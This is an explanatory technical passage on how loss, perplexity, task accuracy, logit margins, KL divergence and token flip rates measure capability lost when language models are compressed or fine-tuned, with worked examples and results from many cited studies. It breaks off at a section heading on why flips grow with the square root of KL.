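# Loss and Task Success as Measures of Lost Capability in Language Models

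## What it means to say a model has lost a capability

A language model is a program that predicts text using billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Engineers often change those weights afterwards to make the model smaller or teach it a new task, and the model can lose abilities as a result. Researchers measure what was lost by how well the model still predicts a given text or by how many tasks it still gets right, and the two measures can give conflicting results. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed the open model Llama-3.1-8B with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both store each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. The GPTQ copy predicted encyclopedia text better than the AWQ copy, but it averaged 57.2% on four sets of financial questions, compared with 61.0% for the AWQ copy and 62.7% for the original.

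### The weights as a point in space

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes only the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It produces a chat reply or a worked math solution by repeating this step, one token at a time.

A model's weights form a list $\theta$ of $d$ numbers, about eight billion for Llama-3.1-8B. The list specifies a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, just as a pair of numbers specifies a point on a map. Any change to the weights, called a perturbation, moves the model from $\theta$ to another point $\theta + \delta$. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this picture to compare random noise with fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. For noise, $\delta$ is a list of random numbers; for fine-tuning, it is the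 fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. Compression methods also perturb the weights. Pruning sets some weights to zero and quantization rounds each weight to a coarse grid, so $\delta$ is the resulting change in the weights.

Small changes to individual weights can add up to a large distance in such a space. Adding 0.001 to every one of eight billion weights moves the point by $0.001 \times \sqrt{8 \times 10^9}$, or about 89. The effect of a move also depends on its direction. Chen and colleagues found regions, which they call basins, where random moves hardly affect task success but a short step in the worst direction ruins the model.

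### Loss and perplexity

Take a fixed text of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, which may follow a prompt $x$. The model's loss on that text is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = e^{L(\theta)}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is in nats. A model that gave probability 1 to every token of the text would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A model that split its probability evenly among seven tokens at every step, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 7. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Ye and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.22 for the original Llama model, 7.49 for the GPTQ copy and 7.62 for the AWQ copy. GPTQ therefore added 0.037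 nats to the loss, and AWQ added 0.054.

Loss is always measured on a particular text, which complicates the comparison of GPTQ with AWQ. The perplexities come from encyclopedia articles and the accuracies from financial questions, so the disagreement may be due as much to the different material as to the different measures. On the study's classification tasks, ranking the compressed models by perplexity gave the same order as ranking them by average drop in score. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, bring the two measures closer together by computing loss only on the reference answers to benchmark problems in mathematics, code and question answering, excluding the prompt tokens. They call the result "capability loss", a slightly risky name because it still measures prediction, and they evaluate task accuracy separately.

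*Compressing LLMs* (2023) reported that the perplexity of several compressed models did not change significantly until pruning had removed about 45 to 60% of their weights, and that perplexity did not reflect subtler changes in what the models could do.

### Teacher forcing and greedy decoding

Every term in the loss formula conditions on the true text, a practice called teacher forcing. If the model gives a different word a higher probability at position 12, its low probability for the true word raises the loss at that position, but the model still predicts position 13 from the true text.

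When a model generates text, it continues from its own output rather than from a reference text. The simplest procedure is greedy decoding, which repeatedly appends the most probable token. It suits the study of damage because it involves no random sampling, so if two copies of a model answer differently under the same conditions, the difference comes from the weights. But an early mistake stays in the context for every later token.

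Some failures appear fully only when a model generates its own text. Ye and colleagues let their models write up to 2,048 tokens per answer under greedy decoding. The uncompressed models typically hit that limit on fewer than 4% of questions, while the most heavily damaged pruned model hit it on about 45%. The overlong outputs were repetitive or off-track reasoning that never reached an answer. Teacher forcing can barely detect this failure, because the reference text ends at the same point whatever the model would have written.

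The two modes give similar results at the level of single tokens. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studied speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having one model draft tokens and another check them. Teacher-forced probabilities predicted how often the checking model would accept a draft under greedy decoding, with a mean relative error of 1.1 to 2.4%. However, the acceptance rate measures agreement between the two models, not correctness.

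### Three ways of scoring

The most direct way to score a model is to measure the probability it gives to a reference text, reported as loss or perplexity. This score is continuous, so it can reflect small changes in the weights. But it depends on one wording, so a model that would solve a problem correctly by another route may still give the reference solution a low probability.

Many multiple-choice benchmarks work differently. The evaluator computes the total log-probability of each listed option and counts the item as correct if the right option comes out on top. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) writes the choice as

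$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} \left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$. The model writes nothing. It is tempting to file this method with loss, since both start from likelihoods, but what comes out for each item is a verdict of 0 or 1, and only the ranking of the options affects it. Suppose the right option has a log-probability of −4 and the best wrong one −5. If damage lowers them to −9 and −10, the right answer has lost 5 nats and the item still counts as correct. If damage moves them to −4.6 and −4.5, the right answer has lost only 0.6 nats and the item is now wrong. How well perplexity tracks such verdicts depends on the benchmark. Under compression, *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* puts the correlation between perplexity and accuracy at 0.77 for HellaSwag, where the model picks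 the likeliest ending to a short scene, and at only 0.20 for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

When a model chooses among four options, guessing earns 25%. Summed log-probabilities favour short options, so Ye and colleagues replaced labels of unequal length with single letters and rotated the letters through every position. Comparing only the listed options also misses any probability the model gives to other tokens. In *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026), repeated fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on textbook prose cut the total probability on the letters A to D from 100% to between 85.1 and 90.8%, with the rest going to tokens that are not valid answers.

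The remaining method has the model generate an answer, which a rule, a test or a judge then marks right or wrong. A rule might compare the final number, a test might run the program the model wrote, and the judge is often another language model. Chen and colleagues write the resulting task success as

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{O}(f_\theta(x))\right]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output on item $x$ of the benchmark $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the marker, which returns 0 or 1.

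The marker is part of the measurement. Ye and colleagues used a DeepSeek model that accepts 0.146 and 14.6% as the same answer, and it agreed with a human on 91.4% of verdicts. When they marked everything again with Claude Sonnet 5, scores rose by four to fifteen points. That is more than the 3.8 points between the GPTQ and AWQ copies, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same marker. (The study's main comparisons, between different texts for guiding the compression, did survive the change of judge.)

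Strict scoring rules can distort results more than judges do. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models in seven ways and asked them the same questions in several formats. One format required the answer twice, separated by a comma. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in that format broke the template, and 79% of those outputs still contained the right answer. Under random damage, the fitted rate of decline was 1.5 times as high for a bare written answer as for choosing among options, and 8 times as high for the answer written twice. A claim that a skill is fragile is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator scored it.

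Scores for generated text can also rise while the model gets worse at something else. In *The Resolution Blind Spot*, the production model's answers shared far more characters with the reference answers than the original model's did (an overlap score of 0.506 against 0.292), but its multiple-choice accuracy in the same domain fell from 70.86% to 67.92%.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Haque (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, credits Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen with first identifying catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, in 1989. They worked on connectionist networks, the small artificial neural networks that cognitive scientists used as models of human memory. When such a network learned new material, it could abruptly lose what it had learned before, a forerunner of the damage fine-tuning can do to language models. Connectionists also lesioned their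 networks directly, a forerunner of compression damage. Wang and Bagci recount that the lesioned networks lost less familiar knowledge first, as patients with semantic dementia do.

Studies of language models have often defined forgetting by benchmark scores. Haque subtracts the final accuracy on a task from the best accuracy at any stage of training, and concedes that accuracy alone may miss something. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, average the relative drop from the initial score over the stages of training. The choice of formula greatly affects how much forgetting a study reports. After Luo and colleagues trained BLOOMZ-7.1b, an open model, on five tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a four-option exam in many subjects, had fallen from 33.08% to 25.61%. Their formula gives 18.37% forgetting. But guessing earns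 25%, so the model's margin above guessing fell from 8.08 points to 0.61, and it lost almost all the ability that this benchmark could detect.

### Three senses of "lost"

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that the field of capability testing has grown up without anyone examining what it means for a model to have a capability. Losing a capability is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the model predicts text less accurately, that it no longer succeeds at a task, or that nobody can get it to succeed any more. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another.

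When a model's loss on some text rises, it predicts that text less well, but the practical effect may be slight. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model of GPT-2's size (127 million weights) on a set of instructions. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, a collection of passages whose last word the model must supply, rose from 38.3 to 94.1, while its accuracy on HellaSwag fell only from 40.2% to 39.8%. Its accuracy on LAMBADA fell more, from 32.4% to 26.8%.

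Task success is measured with a particular prompt, answer format and marker. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a Qwen model's score on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after fine-tuning on medical exam questions. For practical purposes, the fine-tuned model cannot do school mathematics when used this way, but the score does not show whether it has lost the arithmetic or has, for example, learned to answer in a form that the marker rejects.

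Showing that nobody can get the model to succeed is much harder. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance over many queries and prompts is clearly above a baseline. It separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (nudging the model's internal activity) can draw out, from absent ones, which the model has to acquire by training. Checking for a latent capability can take very little effort. Wang and Bagci retested damaged models on items they had gotten wrong when they had to write the answer twice. When they had to write it only once, the same models answered correctly 69% of the time.

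Retraining can make it hard to tell whether a capability was latent or absent, because a network can relearn a skill from nothing with enough training. Recovery after long retraining is therefore poor evidence that any of the capability survived, while recovery after a few steps is more suggestive. Anyone who reports that a capability is absent needs to say how they tried to recover it and for how long.

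## How token probabilities turn into right and wrong answers

Loss and task success both depend on the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. The arithmetic that turns those probabilities into right or wrong answers is simple enough to do by hand, and it accounts for many of the disagreements between the two measures.

### The margin

At each step a model computes a score $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

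$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Let $y$ be the right token and $r$ its strongest rival, meaning the most probable of all the other tokens. The margin is the gap between their log-probabilities:

$$m = \log p_y - \log p_r = z_y - z_r$$

The denominator is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. Greedy decoding picks $y$ when the margin is positive and $r$ when it is negative. A perturbation that moves the two logits by $\Delta z_y$ and $\Delta z_r$ changes the margin by $\Delta z_y - \Delta z_r$, and the choice changes only if the margin crosses zero. If a third token overtakes $r$, it becomes the rival and the same rule applies. Felicio uses the gap between the model's two most probable tokens, regardless of which is right, so changed choices can be studied without an answer key.

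The token's loss, $-\log p_y$, responds to every change in $p_y$, however large the margin. If only two tokens have any real probability, both measures follow from the margin:

$$\text{loss} = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \text{success} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

The loss changes smoothly with the probability of the correct token, while success changes abruptly when another token overtakes it. With more than two possible tokens, the loss doesn't always determine whether the correct one ranks first. *Confidence, Not Perplexity* (2025) gives the example of a correct token with probability 0.4 whose closest rival has either 0.39 or 0.1. The loss is 0.916 nats either way, but the difference in log probability between the two tokens is 0.025 nats in the first case and 1.39 in the second. A small change in the model could therefore make the rival its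 top choice in the first case, while the second would require a much larger change.

Greedy decoding always chooses a token with a probability above one half, so a loss below $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, on the right token guarantees that it is chosen. Every wrong greedy choice therefore has a loss of at least 0.693 nats. An average loss of 0.1 nats over a 200-token solution adds up to 20 nats, which is enough for as many as 28 wrong choices. The average would have to be below about 0.0035 nats to rule out even one. For comparison, the Llama model that Ye and colleagues compressed had a loss of 1.98 nats on Wikipedia text.

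Margins also explain how a benchmark score can stay flat and then collapse. For example, a benchmark might consist of two-way choices whose margins are spread evenly from 1 to 3 nats, and damage might lower every margin by the same amount.

| Fall in every margin (nats) | Average loss (nats) | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0% |

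The loss more than doubles before the model gets a single item wrong. If every margin falls by $s$, the model still gets right only the items whose margin was larger than $s$, so the curve of success against $s$ shows the distribution of the margins. Scores on a benchmark with many margins close to zero would start to fall at once. Real damage lowers some margins more than others and raises some. Whether margins predict which skills fail first has to be judged from the evidence on compression.

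### Loss rises and no answer changes

If a model gives the right option in a two-way choice a probability of 0.90, the odds are 9 to 1 and the margin is $\log 9$, or 2.20 nats. Halving all the logits halves the margin to 1.10 nats, which lowers the odds to 3 to 1 and the probability of the right option to 0.75. The loss rises from 0.105 to 0.288 nats, but the right option is still the more probable one. Halving the logits also leaves the most probable token unchanged at every step of writing, so under greedy decoding the altered model produces the same text as the original.

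Engineers call this operation temperature scaling, and halving the logits corresponds to a temperature of 2. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the top choice. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recommended it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* as a way to correct overconfident classifiers. Their method finds the single multiplier that gives the lowest loss on held-out data and leaves the network unchanged. Researchers could use the same method as a simple check on a damaged model. If they fit a temperature to the original and another to the damaged copy, any part of the gap in loss that disappears did not affect greedy choices.

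The guarantee doesn't hold when a model samples its output at random. Such a model gets the two-way choice right 90% of the time before the change and 75% after it. The ranking of multiple-choice options that are several tokens long can also change, because softmax renormalizes the probabilities at every step. Suppose two options are equally probable until their last token, which has a probability of 0.60 in the first option and 0.55 in the second. If the 0.60 token has forty alternatives at 0.01 each, halving the logits cuts it to 0.16. If the 0.55 token has a single alternative at 0.45, it only drops to about 0.53, so the second option is now more probable.

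Loss can even get worse while success improves. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network to classify small images into 100 categories. Late in training, its loss on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The loss got worse because the network assigned too much probability to its wrong answers.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out this trade-off for a simplified model that makes two-way choices, always with the same confidence $c$, and is right a fraction $a$ of the time:

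$$L = -a \log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.592 nats. A model that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a higher loss, 0.699 nats, despite being more accurate. Rising confidence can also lower a model's loss while its accuracy falls. If a model goes from 90% accuracy with a confidence of 0.6 to 80% accuracy with a confidence of 0.8, its loss improves from 0.551 to 0.500 nats.

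To see whether this happens in practice, Veličković and colleagues saved a small model every 100 steps as it learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. On strings no longer than those in training, lower loss went strongly with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, higher loss tended to go with higher accuracy, and the most accurate version had one of the highest losses. The risk is greatest when a model's confidence has shifted and the test material is unlike the training data. Fine-tuning can cause such a shift. Mattei and Loureiro cite evidence that pretrained language models are fairly well calibrated and that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can make them less so.

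### One token changes the answer

Success can also change when the loss hardly does. Suppose one digit decides the result of a 200-token solution to a math problem, and the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3. Damage shifts these to 0.4 and 0.5. The right digit's margin over the wrong one falls from 0.69 to −0.22 nats, so greedy decoding picks the wrong digit and the final answer is wrong. The loss at that position rises by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405 nats, but the average over 200 tokens rises by only 0.002. GPTQ compression added eighteen times as much to Llama's loss on Wikipedia text. If the other 199 tokens each became 0.3% more probable, the average loss would fall even though the answer would still be wrong.

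Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, searched for such decisive tokens. They took school math problems that a model had solved under greedy decoding, replaced each token of the solution in turn with the model's second and third choices, and let the model continue from there. They called a token critical if both replacements led to a wrong final answer. Often fewer than 12% of the tokens were critical. At most positions, then, at least one replacement still led to the right answer, yet average loss gives all positions the same weight. Ruan and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the critical tokens alone. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.2% on eleven math benchmarks after this training, against 52.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on every token, which is decent evidence that the test identifies tokens that matter.

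Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, measured how a model's chance of success changes as it writes a solution. At each position, they had the model finish the solution 64 times and recorded the share of attempts that ended correctly. They call a token a cliff if it lowers this share by more than 0.1 plus an allowance for sampling noise. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B was factorizing 1,092 and wrote a 7 where a 3 belonged, and most continuations from there failed. The researchers also took the same model's failed solutions to a set of school math problems and restarted them at the first cliff. Of the new attempts, 60% succeeded when they removed the cliff token, compared with 23% when they kept it.

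Many of these mistakes were tokens that the model had chosen with near certainty. In Qwen3-8B, 47.9% of the cliffs had a probability of about 99% or more. A small margin between candidate tokens therefore explains only some failures. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) lists several other studies in which single tokens changed the outcome of a solution, particularly at points where the model was uncertain.

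Veličković and colleagues prove that averaging the loss over a string can hide an error almost completely. They consider a transformer, the standard design for language models, that can copy a certain string of bits at any length, with a confidence of at least $1-\gamma$ for each bit. If one bit of a very long version is flipped, the model's output barely changes, so it writes the original string again and gets the copy wrong. Its loss is high at the flipped bit and low everywhere else. As the string grows, the flipped bit counts for less in the average, and the average loss falls to $-\log(1-\gamma)$ or lower, which is zero for a fully confident model. The proof assumes that no probability reaches zero, and it conditions on the model's own output, so this is not quite teacher forcing. Experiments with a small transformer and with Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, though Gemma's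 results were noisy.

### Length

When a model samples its answer, each extra token is another chance to go wrong. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the chance of getting all ten is $0.99^{10}$, or 0.90. If damage lowers each probability to 0.95, the chance is 0.60. The loss per token has gone up by only 0.04 nats. For $n$ tokens with the same probability $p$, and so the same loss $\ell = -\log p$, the chance of an exact match is

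$$S = p^n = e^{-n\ell}$$

| Tokens in the answer | $p = 0.999$ | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.00004 |

When a model samples an answer of $n$ tokens, its chance of getting the whole answer right halves with every $0.693/n$ nats added to the loss per token. For a 200-token answer that is 0.0035 nats, a change few compression reports would mention. With greedy decoding, a model that gives each of ten correct tokens a probability of 0.95 gets the whole answer right every time, because all ten margins are positive. Length still matters, because a longer answer has more margins that damage can push below zero.

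The formula $p^n$ assumes that errors at different positions are independent and equally likely. Multiplying the token probabilities of one particular reference answer doesn't require independence, because each probability already takes the earlier tokens into account, and the product is the exact chance of sampling that answer. The assumption comes in when a single average $p$ is used for every position of every item. Suppose that damage leaves half of the ten-token items at a probability of 1 per token and lowers the other half to 0.90. The average is still 0.95, but the expected success is 0.67 instead of 0.60, because the errors are concentrated in items that were likely to fail anyway. Veličković and colleagues use a cautious alternative, Boole's inequality, by which the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate chances. That gives a ceiling of 0.10 for ten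 tokens at 0.99 and 0.50 for ten tokens at 0.95, however the errors depend on each other.

Worked solutions break the assumption in two further ways. Many different texts can reach the right answer, so the chance of success is higher than the chance of reproducing one reference text. Models also correct themselves. Of the 358 solutions in which Ko and colleagues found at least one cliff, 32.4% still ended correctly. In one of them, the chance of success dropped from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Then the model wrote "But wait" and began to redo its arithmetic, and the chance rose to 0.80. The length formula is therefore most reliable for short answers with one correct form, such as the digits of a sum, and can greatly underestimate the chance of success for long reasoning.

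### The debate over sudden abilities

The length formula became well known through an argument about how models gain abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that large models have and small models lack, so that extrapolating from small models would not predict them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored.

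The researchers assume that the loss per token, $\ell$, falls smoothly as models grow. If an answer counts only when all $n$ tokens are right, success stays close to zero while $n\ell$ is large and rises steeply once $n\ell$ falls to about 1. The researchers tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When an exact answer of four or five digits was required, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When the same outputs were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the improvement was gradual.

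Small test sets made the jumps look sharper. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had labelled abilities as emergent. More than 92% of the labelled cases used exact match or multiple choice scoring, both of which give 0 or 1 per item.

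The paper treats token errors as independent, though it acknowledges in a footnote that they are not, and one step in its appendix is an approximation that it admits is not rigorous. It claims that some reported emergent abilities were artifacts of the analysis, but not that emergent abilities are impossible.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) challenges the idea that the jumps disappear under a continuous measure. It tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, over the course of training. Accuracy began to improve only once the loss on the training text had fallen below a certain value. The same threshold appeared in the probability of the correct choice and in the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based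 Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including KL divergence and the length of the words a model produces, and takes them as signs of a real reorganization. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the form of a metric matters less than what a score means for mastery of the task.

These replies make a good case that some changes during training are sudden on any scale. But as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, a jump in exact-match scores is not enough to infer a jump inside the model. The same caution applies when a model is losing abilities. A steady rise in loss per token could fully explain a score that collapses after slightly more pruning, and a model that scores zero on a small test could have a low but nonzero success rate. The collapse still matters to anyone who needs correct answers, because a sum with one wrong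 digit is wrong even if edit distance changes smoothly as the model is pruned.

### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice questions often have answers of only a token or two, so length cannot explain why their scores are hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the wrong options. They divided the right option's probability by the total for all the listed options to get its share:

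$$p^{\text{choices}}(\text{right}) = \frac{p(\text{right})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

If the right option has more than half of the total probability across the options, the item is always scored correct. With four options, it is always scored wrong if the right option has less than a quarter. Between these values, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. Suppose the right option has 0.4. If the three wrong options have 0.2 each, the item is correct. If damage to the model changes those three values to 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, the item is wrong, but a loss computed only on reference answers stays the same because the probability of the right answer has not changed.

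The 2024 study measured how much predictability is lost at each step of the calculation, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, it calculated the correlation between the score and the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the options reduced that figure to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, though continuous, did little to help because it also depends on the wrong options, so making a metric continuous may not be enough to make it predictable.

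Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explain why such shifts need not cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes whether the model answers correctly only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, which may make it possible to forecast both. But for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude.

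### Predicting task success from loss

Researchers who train models would like to predict task success from loss, because loss is cheap to measure and follows regular trends. A common method is to fit an S-shaped curve:

$$S(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

Here $b$ is the score when the loss is very high (usually the guessing rate), $a + b$ is the ceiling, $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint, and $k$ sets the steepness and is negative because success falls as loss rises. The shape is plausible because, if most margins lie near a typical value, moving them all together changes the score slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

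However, the relationship between loss and task performance is unreliable as a general law. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could alter the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that predicting accuracy directly from the amount of training computation worked better than predicting the loss first and converting it to accuracy, whether the conversion was linear or S-shaped.

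Much of the trouble seems to come from averaging, which, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out, gives every token equal weight even though some tokens reveal more than others about a particular skill. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its earlier accuracies and the individual probabilities of 256,000 tokens. The network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future average loss.

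That comparison is slightly unfair to loss, because the network also received past accuracies and the curve did not. A more informative comparison uses two other versions of the network, one given only past accuracies and the other also given the average token probability. The version with the average did worse than the one with accuracies alone on eight of the ten main benchmarks. The version given the separate probabilities beat both on all ten. On HellaSwag, its error was 0.5 points, compared with 0.9 for accuracies alone and 1.8 with the average.

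Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, reached a similar result with a different method. They ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Ranking the models by loss on general web text correlated at only 0.36 with the true ranking, and a weighted loss on expert solutions did no better, at 0.33. The researchers then computed 80 statistics from each model's teacher-forced predictions on expert solutions, such as how often the expert's token was the model's first choice. A weighted combination of these reached 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the weights. When they limited themselves to one statistic, they most often selected the share of expert tokens that were the model's first choice, with rare tokens counting for more, which amounts to counting positive margins. Teacher-forced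 probabilities evidently contain much information about task success that is lost when their logarithms are averaged.

All of these studies compare trained models or follow a model through training, and none of them damages a model after training. A model trained to a loss of 2.0 nats may have quite different losses on individual tokens from a better model that was pruned until its loss rose to 2.0, so a curve fitted to the first may not hold for the second.

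## How far the output probabilities move and how many token choices change

Researchers can also compare a changed model directly with its original. They run both models on the same text under teacher forcing and compare the next-token probabilities at every position. They don't need to know whether the text is correct, because the original model serves as the standard. This method suits engineers who want a compressed copy to behave exactly like the model it replaces.

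### KL divergence, total variation and token flips

Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the original model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ the probability that the changed model gives it. The KL divergence and total variation (TV) at that position are

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\bigl[\log p_t(v) - \log q_t(v)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{TV}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \bigl|q_t(v) - p_t(v)\bigr|$$

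Without the subscript, KL and TV stand for the averages of these values over all $T$ positions of a text. The token flip rate is the share of positions where the two models have different first choices:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max p_t \neq \arg\max q_t\right]$$

KL divergence is in nats and has no upper limit, while total variation runs from 0 to 1.

Total variation is the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, as Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Accuracy is Not Enough*. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, use one minus total variation, which is the highest possible chance that the two models pick the same token when their sampling is coordinated. They argue that a KL value is hard to interpret by itself. Pinsker's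 inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \leq \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, converts it into an upper bound on total variation, so a KL of 0.02 nats allows a total variation of at most 0.10, but the bound is loose.

Here are two positions with three possible tokens each:

| Original probabilities | Changed probabilities | KL (nats) | Total variation | Token flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.08 | yes |
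| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.08 | no |

The same amount of probability moves in both rows, but KL is higher in the row where the first-choice token stays the same. So neither distance determines whether the first choice changes at a single position. Any regular relationship between these distances and the number of changed tokens must come from averaging over many positions.

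### How these distances differ from loss

KL is the extra loss that the changed model would have on text sampled from the original:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log q(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log p(y)]$$

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) states the same idea in terms of file compression, where KL is the expected number of extra bits needed to encode samples from one distribution with a code designed for another.

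On text from any other source, loss can rise or fall. In the first row of the table, the loss rises by 0.174 nats if the text continues with the first token and falls by 0.182 nats if it continues with the second. The KL is 0.014 nats in both cases. If further training makes a model much better at predicting legal contracts, its loss on contracts falls, but its KL from the original model is large. These distances therefore measure how much a model has changed, and a large change may be an improvement.

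Small distances are also prone to numerical error. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that the standard KL function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, was least reliable for the quantized models closest to the original. Felicio found a similar problem with token flips. In the 16-bit number format that many models use, the two leading logits were exactly equal at a median 1.16% of greedy steps, and these ties dominated the flips under the smallest perturbations. Felicio therefore recomputed the output layer in 32 bits for most of the tests.

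### 802 altered copies of 19 models

Compression reports often give an average KL, and their readers would like to know how many changed token choices it corresponds to. Felicio set out to measure this using 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights.

The 802 altered copies came from nine kinds of perturbation. Four are forms of quantization: plain rounding of the weights, GPTQ, AWQ, and rounding of the KV cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Three prune weights: magnitude pruning, Wanda, and SparseGPT. Of the remaining two, one removes whole layers and the other adds random noise to the weights.

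The five corpora were GSM8K, the English MMLU exam, a mixture of GSM8K and MMLU questions translated into Portuguese, the models' own continuations of Wikipedia excerpts, and the real continuations of those excerpts. For every corpus except the real continuations, the original model first wrote the text by greedy decoding. Felicio then scored each altered copy on the text by teacher forcing. The study treats the 54 pairs of a model and a corpus as its independent cases, since copies of one model tested on one corpus have much in common. The design is uneven, with the Portuguese mixture accounting for 45% of the copies tested.

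### Why flips grow with the square root of KL

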